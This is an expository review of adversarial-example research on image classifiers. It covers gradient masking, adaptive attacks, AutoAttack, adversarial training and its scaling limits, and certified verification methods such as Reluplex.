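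Shattered gradients come from a step in the computation that has no derivative or is numerically unstable, so that the gradient is missing or wrong. Several of the defences cleaned up the image with a function g, such as JPEG compression, before passing it to an ordinary classifier f. Athalye and colleagues ran such a defence as designed to get its answer, but when they sent the gradient backwards they replaced g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation. A cleaning step is supposed to leave the image much as it was, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest replacement is a function that does nothing and has a derivative of 1:

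∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

Each step is slightly wrong and the attack needs more of them, but over many steps it still arrives at an adversarial example.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices every time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages over n draws of the random transformation t:

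∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

One of the nine defences resized each 299-pixel-wide photograph to a random width of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. That allows about 12,500 combinations, and its designers wrote that an attack over a larger set of them would be "computationally impossible". But an attacker only has to sample a few combinations at each step. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero this way, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

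Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs a network repeatedly in a loop, feeding each output back in. Backpropagation multiplies in another factor for every pass, and a long product tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large. The attacker can avoid this by searching in a different space, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. If the loop g maps every image into a restricted set, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that produces only members of that set. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), so the loop leaves the image unchanged, and the attacker can search over z and differentiate through h alone.

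### Thermometer encoding step by step

One of the preprocessing defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With l levels, digit k of the code is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

so with ten levels a pixel of 0.69 becomes 1111110000. Its designers, Buckman and colleagues, wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They attacked it with a version of PGD adapted to discrete codes. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 per pixel (about 8 brightness steps), they reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training.

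Raising the pixel from 0.69 to 0.699 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 flips the seventh digit. The derivative of the code is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps, so ordinary backpropagation gives the attacker nothing. On the backward pass only, Athalye and colleagues replaced τ with a function that rises gradually:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

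At 0.69 the first six entries of τ̂ have a slope of 1 and the other four a slope of 0. The attack on this pixel then runs as follows:

1. Encode the image with the real τ and run the network to get the loss.
2. Backpropagate as far as the code, which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the ten digits.
3. Add up the derivatives for the first six digits and treat the sum as the pixel's gradient.
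4. Move the pixel a small step in the direction of that sum's sign, keep it within the budget, and repeat.

If the six derivatives were 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.1 and −0.2, their sum would be 0.3 and the pixel's value would go up. The estimate is crude and leaves out the seventh digit, which is the next one to flip, but it was good enough to reduce the accuracy of the encoding alone from 50% to zero at the same budget, and to 1% at half that budget.

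When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30% under a stronger attack. The network that Mądry's group had trained on PGD examples kept 47% with no encoding at all, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. The encoded network had been trained only on examples from a weak attack, which did not include the ones that could fool it.

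### The accuracies that were left

The table gives robust accuracy before and after the new attacks. Datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the defences cannot be ranked. Where the designers also combined a defence with adversarial training, the figures are for the defence alone.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Result its designers reported | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
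| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random neurons | Stochastic | Tested only with a one-step attack | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring images | Shattered | Their own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
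| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 70% to over 95%, with no limit on the change | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training on PGD examples | None found | About the same | 47% |

The 55% for Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST by Samangouei and colleagues, needs explanation. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, it searches for the z whose picture is closest to that image and classifies the picture instead. The flaw is that the generator's pictures include adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues searched over z directly and, for each test digit, found a nearby generated picture that the classifier got wrong. On average, these pictures were only 1.46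 times as far from the test digits as adversarial examples need to be without a defence.

A Defense-GAN that always found the closest picture would leave these adversarial examples unchanged, and its accuracy would be zero. The actual Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and often ends up at a slightly different picture, which accidentally spoils the attack. Athalye and colleagues returned to approximating the backward pass, and this attack succeeded on 45% of the digits. The imprecise search, rather than the idea behind the defence, protected the other 55%, and a better attack might well lower that figure.

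### Five warning signs

The test results for thermometer encoding already contained a clue. Adversarial examples transferred from another network had cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, with far more information, had left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues listed this pattern among five signs that a network is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
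- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each sign is either a weaker attack beating a stronger one or an attack failing where a working attack would have to succeed. For example, no classifier can resist unlimited changes, because the attacker could replace the whole picture, yet Defense-GAN had apparently resisted them.

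Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might miss some cases, but other researchers began to claim genuine robustness for any defence that showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, offered parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs, and the network learns how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

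Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4 brightness steps. Under PGD, one version of the noisy network kept 60.6% accuracy, against 50.9% for an adversarially trained network without noise. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had reduced robustness. A defence can therefore pass all five tests even when its whole gain comes from masking. The signs are still useful, because a defence that shows one of them has almost certainly not faced a working attack.

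### The guidelines of 2019 and thirteen more failures

Carlini, Athalye, Mądry, Goodfellow and others together wrote guidance on how to test a defence properly. Their main recommendation was to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Even the best existing attacks have settings tuned on earlier defences, so a new defence may stop them without being robust. They advised designers to ask why an attack fails and change it until it works or there is nothing left to try. They saw no point in testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers in their study of ten detectors only to show that some detectors failed even against them. They regretted not having said so explicitly, and discouraged other researchers from citing the study in support of such tests.

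The guidelines include a long checklist, with each item chosen because it would have exposed the flaw in several real evaluations. Designers should check that doubling the number of steps does not help the attack, try attacks that use no gradients, and release their code and trained network. They should also combine the results of different attacks for each image. If two attacks fool opposite halves of the images, a table that lists them separately shows 50% accuracy against each, even though every image can be fooled by one of them. Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the list mechanically, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and pointing out that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry's, did not satisfy them all.

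The advice changed practice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defence papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended or ordinary baseline network. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported every defence they chose.

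One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, disrupted gradients on purpose. In each layer it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could switch different neurons on and make the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10. Their attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and their black-box test relied on adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near an image and saw a series of small plateaus with sudden drops between them. The gradient at a point describes the slope of one plateau but not the drops, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each step to recover the overall slope. After 100 such steps, the network's accuracy was 0.16%.

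Another defence detected adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and measuring how far the logits moved. PGD tends to produce images that the network classifies with unusually high confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack produces images close to the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the label. The detector caught both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The network classified the resulting images with normal confidence, and the detector caught at most 17% of them. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some natural images.

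Some of the thirteen defences had simpler flaws. One ended with the operation log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients unstable when run on a computer. Attacks succeeded once the operation was removed. A generative classifier for MNIST gave inconsistent answers, getting 5% to 10% of unaltered digits wrong on each run, so an attacker could resubmit the same digit until the classifier made a mistake.

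None of these attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the fault was "methodological rather than technical", because researchers had the tools to test their defences properly but used them badly, often by reusing an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, instead built a test with nothing to adjust, because they had seen researchers try to follow the guidelines and still test their defences incorrectly. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

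Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and stalls if that size is poorly chosen. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, projecting back whenever the perturbation exceeds it. At set intervals, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best point so far.

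One version of Auto-PGD raises the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when the logits are large, as it did with defensive distillation. The other version uses a loss that rescaling the logits cannot affect:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the next two have 4 and 1, the loss is −5/8. With logits of 900, 400 and 100 the loss is still −5/8, whereas a computer would round the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

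The remaining two attacks add variety. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the change within a size limit that gives the highest loss. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not hinder it. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that made no random choices, and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight, and one MNIST defence fell from 64% to zero. The mixture of attacks mattered, because the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD used alone overstated robust accuracy by as much as 89 points, while the version with the new loss was never more than 12 points off.

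A fixed test can miss some of a defence's weaknesses, as happened with k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy under attack of one network from that paper from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mostly through Square Attack. That was enough to show that the defence was much weaker than reported, but an attack designed for it reduced the accuracy of another of the paper's networks to almost zero. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

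AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack tests each network at only one budget and doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. Changing the budget can change the ranking. When they varied it on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places. They assembled new sets of attacks from a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest change to an input that fools the network, giving more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. On 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. They can also measure how close a set comes to the best result of the whole pool, but this comparison can't account for attacks that nobody has thought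 of.

### Old mistakes and automated attackers

Bad testing continued after standard tests were introduced. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews recent work on testing, describes two cases from 2025. Kassis and colleagues re-examined diffusion purification, which tries to remove the attacker's change by adding noise to an image and then using an image-generating model to remove the noise. They found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the model incorrectly and had tried too few random draws. When they fixed both errors, the robustness collapsed. Athalye and colleagues had documented much the same mistakes seven years earlier. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can itself mask gradients under some training settings.

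If checking a defence takes weeks of expert work, most defences will never be checked properly, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models could do it. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini and others published in 2025, measures how often an agent built on a language model can break a defence by itself. As Talluri reports the results, the best agent broke 75% of simplified exercises modelled on hacking competitions but only 13% of defences in their original research code. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in their original code, so success on the exercises was evidently a poor guide to success on real code. These results probably understate what agents could do by late 2026, but they already qualify the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

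### What better testing could not fix

Bad testing explains why so many papers reported 50% or 80% accuracy under attack when the true figure was near zero, but not why the true figure was so low. A perfect test from the start would have kept most of these defences from being published without making any network more robust.

The diagnosis is also partly circular, since any defence that is later broken was by definition inadequately tested. It is still informative because well-known tools were enough to break the thirteen defences of 2020, so their designers could have found the weaknesses themselves.

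The carefully tested defences are better evidence on this point, because poor testing cannot explain their failures. Two of the nine ICLR defences, both using adversarial training, showed no obfuscated gradients, and their designers had run strong attacks and reported modest accuracy. Later tests reduced such results only slightly. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network under attack from 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of the best network in the comparison, which had extra training data, from 62.5% to 59.5%. These networks classify 87% and 90% of unaltered images correctly, but an attacker who changes pixels by at most 8 brightness steps can still make them fail on about half and a third, respectively, of the images they would otherwise get right.

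The weaker claim that poor testing contributed to the failure of defences is easier to defend. Carlini and colleagues call the difficulty of testing "a large contributing factor", and Croce and Hein argue that unreliable results slow research down because nobody can tell good ideas from bad ones. Researchers surely lost time building on defences that did not work, though it is hard to say how much. By 2020 they had a common test that took little compute and filtered out many of the false leads, and the networks it showed to be most robust on CIFAR-10 still used variations on adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives a similar account: adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

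## The view that training on worst-case inputs will solve it

When Mądry and colleagues proposed adversarial training on PGD examples in 2017, they argued that earlier defences had targeted particular attacks. They wanted researchers to define what a robust network has to achieve and train for exactly that. Their first results gave them hope that robust networks "may be within current reach".

### Security as a min-max problem

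Mądry and colleagues wrote their goal, a small average loss under the worst permitted change to each image, as a single training problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximately solves the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem. The defender has to solve the outer minimum by finding weights θ that keep the attacker's best result low. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s.

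On this view, single-step adversarial training failed because FGSM is poor at finding worst-case inputs. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of new FGSM examples but 0.0% of PGD examples.

The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD climbs only one of them from each starting point. The peaks are about as far apart as random points would be, so PGD misses most of them. This should matter little, because the 100,000 random starts per image had shown that the peaks are nearly the same height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD. They compared this with modern cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their strongest PGD attack left their CIFAR-10 network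 with 45.8% accuracy, and AutoAttack later lowered that by only about two percentage points.

The outer problem has a difficulty of its own. Whenever training changes the weights, the worst perturbation changes as well, so it is not obvious that a gradient computed at the old worst image points the right way. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, deals with this. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. If a single perturbation δ* reaches that maximum, and the loss is smooth enough, then

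∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

In other words, the defender can find the worst image, treat it as fixed and take an ordinary training step on it.

The three-input classifier from the first section shows why this works. Its weights were (2, −1, 1), and with a budget of 0.1 the attacker changed the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.0), for a score of −0.2. Suppose training raises the first weight from 2 to 2.1. If the altered input stays fixed, its score rises by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Now suppose the attacker can respond to the new weights. The original input scores 0.25 under these weights, and the best attack lowers that by 0.1 × (2.1 + 1 + 1) = 0.41 to −0.16, which is also a rise of 0.04 from −0.2.

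Neither condition of the theorem holds exactly for a deep network. The loss has kinks because the network's simple nonlinear functions have them, and PGD finds a local peak that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues expect that training will never land exactly on a kink. To handle the possibility of a higher peak, they apply the theorem to a smaller region where PGD's peak is the highest. A training step then lowers the loss at that adversarial example, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that it lowers the loss at a higher peak elsewhere. In their experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

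They also found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification does. A simple boundary can separate two sets of points, but one that must also avoid a small box around every point may need many more bends. A very small MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, learned to classify digits under ordinary training but gave every image the same label under PGD training. Size had a weaker effect on robustness on CIFAR-10, where making the layers of a PGD-trained network ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% but accuracy under attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

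### One training iteration and its price

Each iteration of adversarial training runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Take k steps of PGD on each image, holding the current weights fixed.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, using the original labels.
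5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

The attack in step 3 has to be run again each time because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from only one starting point per image in each iteration, since the image would get a new random start the next time it came up.

Step 3 takes most of the compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of running the network once on a batch. Backpropagation to the weights takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so an ordinary training iteration takes three. An attack step takes two, because its backward pass computes only the gradient for the image and so takes about as much compute as one forward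 pass. By this count, the seven attack steps that Mądry's group used on CIFAR-10 take 14 forward passes, and the weight update brings the iteration to 17, nearly six times as many as an ordinary iteration. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps and a more elaborate loss, and their iteration took 27 forward passes, nine times as many as an ordinary one.

### What the first networks achieved

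The table gives the accuracy of the two main networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. The white-box figures come from their strongest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per pixel (ℓ∞) | 0.3 of the brightness range | 8 of 255 brightness steps |
| PGD steps during training | 40 | 7 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
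| Under FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Under the strongest white-box PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| On PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The MNIST result looked close to a solution partly because of the peculiarities of that dataset. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which rescaled the image and set everything below a threshold to zero. The network had learned to do much the same thing as the pixel rounding that Tramèr and colleagues had tried on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness on CIFAR-10 "still far from satisfactory", but expected larger networks and more work along the same lines to improve it.

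### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The first well-known change was to the loss. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES, which in its usual form minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives for image x, and KL measures how much two such lists differ. The first term penalises errors on the unaltered image, while the second penalises any change in the probabilities when the image is slightly altered, whether or not the label is correct. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on a photograph and 60% on an altered version, the second term penalises the drop even though the label is still right. The designer chooses β to set how much clean accuracy to give up for stability.

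A year later, Rice, Wong and Kolter described an obstacle they called robust overfitting. An ordinary network can usually keep training long after it fits its training images perfectly without getting worse on new ones. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, as the network memorises the small regions around particular images. Rice and colleagues found that stopping at the peak gave plain PGD training nearly all the benefit claimed for newer algorithms, including TRADES, so part of the apparent progress in methods had come from when researchers stopped training.

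More images were a better remedy, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added half a million photographs that an ordinary network had labelled. Others then trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 itself and used the millions of labelled images it produced for adversarial training. The generator learns only from the original 50,000 photographs, but its output varies enough that the classifier need not train on the same image hundreds of times. By 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues were using 50 million synthetic images. Peng and colleagues gained a little more robustness the same year by changing the network's design.

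| Year | Network | Extra training images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 59.5% |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 73.7% |

All four networks had the same budget of 8 brightness steps, and training for each repeated the five steps listed above. The number of images and the size of the networks varied most.

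### What a scaling study predicts

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more of the same would finish the job. They borrowed the method that developers of language models use to predict how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. They trained eight sizes of one network design, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. Each run drew its images from one of seven generators of different quality and, with rare exceptions, used each image only once. In total they made more than 230 training runs. To the results they fitted the formula

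L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generator, which lets the formula predict what would happen with synthetic images as good as real ones.

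According to the fits, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic data is good. By that standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the record holder. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation than anyone had before. They trained their largest network on 500 million images, drawn from a stock of 300 million synthetic images and some real ones. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so an attacker can still make it fail on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

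Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens near 90% accuracy on attacked images, even with unlimited perfect data. Based on a small test, they put human accuracy on such images at about the same level. They forecast that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their record network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations.

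An extrapolation across nearly nine powers of ten deserves caution. The ceiling also depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three versions, and the simplest has no term for a minimum loss. For one of the generators, that version predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the other two put the minimum, even with unlimited computation, at 0.55 or 0.56. The runs tried so far are too small to show which is right. The fits cover one dataset, one family of networks and one way of training, and a better algorithm could move the whole curve. It is more certain that, within the tested range, each further point of robustness takes much more computation than the last.

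Training methods that need less computation have so far made little difference on this scale. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ordinary images first and switched to adversarial examples later. They report that this reduced computation by 8% to 25%, with equal or slightly better robustness. They also tested the older idea of gradually strengthening the attack during training, which often improved accuracy on clean images but did not consistently improve robustness.

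### Steady progress or a plateau

In April 2026 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.71%. The second entry was the same network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a version of Auto-PGD that approximates the backward pass through MeanSparse cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes, a 2023 network with MeanSparse added scored 44.78% under AutoAttack but only 42.25% under the adapted attack. RobustBench therefore ranked it below the unmodified 2023 network, which has 42.66%.

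The leaderboard standings had not changed by September 2026, when Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, treated the same two CIFAR-10 networks as its best. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of the accuracy lost in making networks robust, used 98 networks from this leaderboard, the newest from 2024.

For ImageNet, researchers normally use a budget of 4 brightness steps, half that for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report figures for four strong networks. The best, a transformer called Swin-L, correctly classified 79.7% of unaltered photographs and 62.3% under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, classified 60.1% correctly under the same attack. Both networks are on the RobustBench leaderboard, but these figures come from a separate test on 1,000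 photographs, so they have a margin of error of about three percentage points and may differ from the leaderboard's.

Supporters of training on worst-case inputs can point to considerable evidence. In 2016, the accuracy of the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples fell to 29.1% under an iterated attack with a budget of only 2 brightness steps. Ten years later, Swin-L keeps twice that accuracy at twice the budget. The results have also lasted. RobustBench lists 73.71% as both the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network, so no attack on record there has lowered it, whereas attacks cut the accuracy of most defences in the previous two sections to almost zero. The gains came from using a strong attack during training and a large enough network, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed in 2017, and from more data.

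Nicholas Carlini draws a different conclusion from the same history. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk given about four years after AutoAttack appeared, he showed a plot of the best CIFAR-10 results over time. In 2020 he had been optimistic, because the points lay roughly on a straight line that would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, he said, "We plateaued." He added that researchers had by then written over nine thousand papers, and suggested that the problem they had chosen might be too hard.

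Carlini's word "plateau" is too strong for the years he was describing, when accuracy rose from 59.5% to over 70%, but progress did slow a lot. Percentages get harder to raise as they approach 100, so a fairer measure is the ratio of images classified correctly under attack to images that are not. That ratio nearly doubled in two years, from 0.79 in 2017 to 1.47 in 2019. It then took five years to nearly double again, reaching 2.80 in 2024. At the earlier pace it would have reached about 7 by then, or 88% accuracy. The leaderboard has not moved since 2024, so "plateau" fits better now than when Carlini used it. Some of the standstill may reflect a loss of interest, as few groups want to use 10²¹ operations on a benchmark of tiny images.

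The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Adversarial training is sound in that its results survive attacks, and Carlini does not dispute that. But later results do not support the hope of 2017 that more capacity and stronger training attacks would soon close the gap. Over seven years, larger networks raised the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74%, and the researchers who reached 74% expect that closing the rest of the gap the same way would take an impractical amount of computation.

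### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

If the computation needed for adversarial training is the obstacle, a network that is robust by design would be very valuable. Habibi and colleagues say they have built one from artificial oscillators. Each oscillator is a small arrow that rotates over a few time steps while its neighbours pull it towards a common direction. A perturbation that disturbs some of the arrows is meant to fade as the others pull them back. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns labels, all without any adversarial examples. By the researchers' count, training it took 358 times less computation than training the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

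The arrows start in random positions, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which runs only the two forms of Auto-PGD and averages each gradient over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation budget, the oscillator network with predictive training kept 76.63% accuracy, compared with 64.98% for oscillators without that training and 0.17% for an ordinary network with it. Taken at face value, 76.63% is higher than any result on RobustBench.

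Other results in the same paper cast doubt on it. Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attacker who never looks at the network therefore does more damage than one who has its gradients, which is one of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. By contrast, PGD examples made on an ordinary copy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lowered that network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%, while white-box attacks cut it to 45.8%. The transferred examples also show that the oscillator network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, which is below the top of the leaderboard.

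The apparent robustness also depends suspiciously on one setting. With arrows that rotate in two dimensions the network appears robust, but with four dimensions its clean accuracy rises to 92.06% and its robust accuracy drops to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two dimensions hold the arrows in a tighter consensus. It may also be that the two-dimensional version spoils the gradients that many attacks rely on, while the four-dimensional version does not. The Square Attack result is some evidence against this, because that attack uses no gradients and still left accuracy at 81.81%, when a network that only masked its gradients might be expected to do worse. But Square Attack is weak on its own, and the transferred examples had already revealed errors that it missed.

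Clues of this kind can help an attacker break a defence quickly. In his talk, Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference whose accuracy rose from 92% to nearly 100% when he ran its designers' own attack. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The tests of the oscillator network are adaptive only in that they average over its random starting positions. None targets the oscillators themselves, and the team that built the network ran them all. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower its accuracy further. An obvious one would start PGD from the transferred examples, which already fool the network on images where the white-box attack failed.

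## The view that only a proof counts as a defence

No number of failed attacks could show that the oscillator network is robust. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, called this situation untenable. Being fooled even once may do great harm, so they thought attackers were effectively winning as long as defenders could only list attacks that had failed. They wanted a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no change within the budget alters the label. Such a proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

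Even a strong attack can miss an adversarial example on a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on a handwritten 8 in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The network still classified the image as an 8 after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, but an exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a 2.

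Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget can alter the classification. The network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, which is a lower limit, and its measured accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit.

### Checking every case

Many networks use a nonlinear function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(a) = max(0, a). If we knew which ReLUs had positive inputs, the network would be linear, and a standard solver could quickly find the worst permitted change. But changing the image can switch ReLUs on or off, and n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no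 known method is fast in every case.

Their program, Reluplex, is designed to avoid most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output, whose values may be inconsistent at first. The program repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a ReLU on and one with it off, only after it has repaired that ReLU five times.

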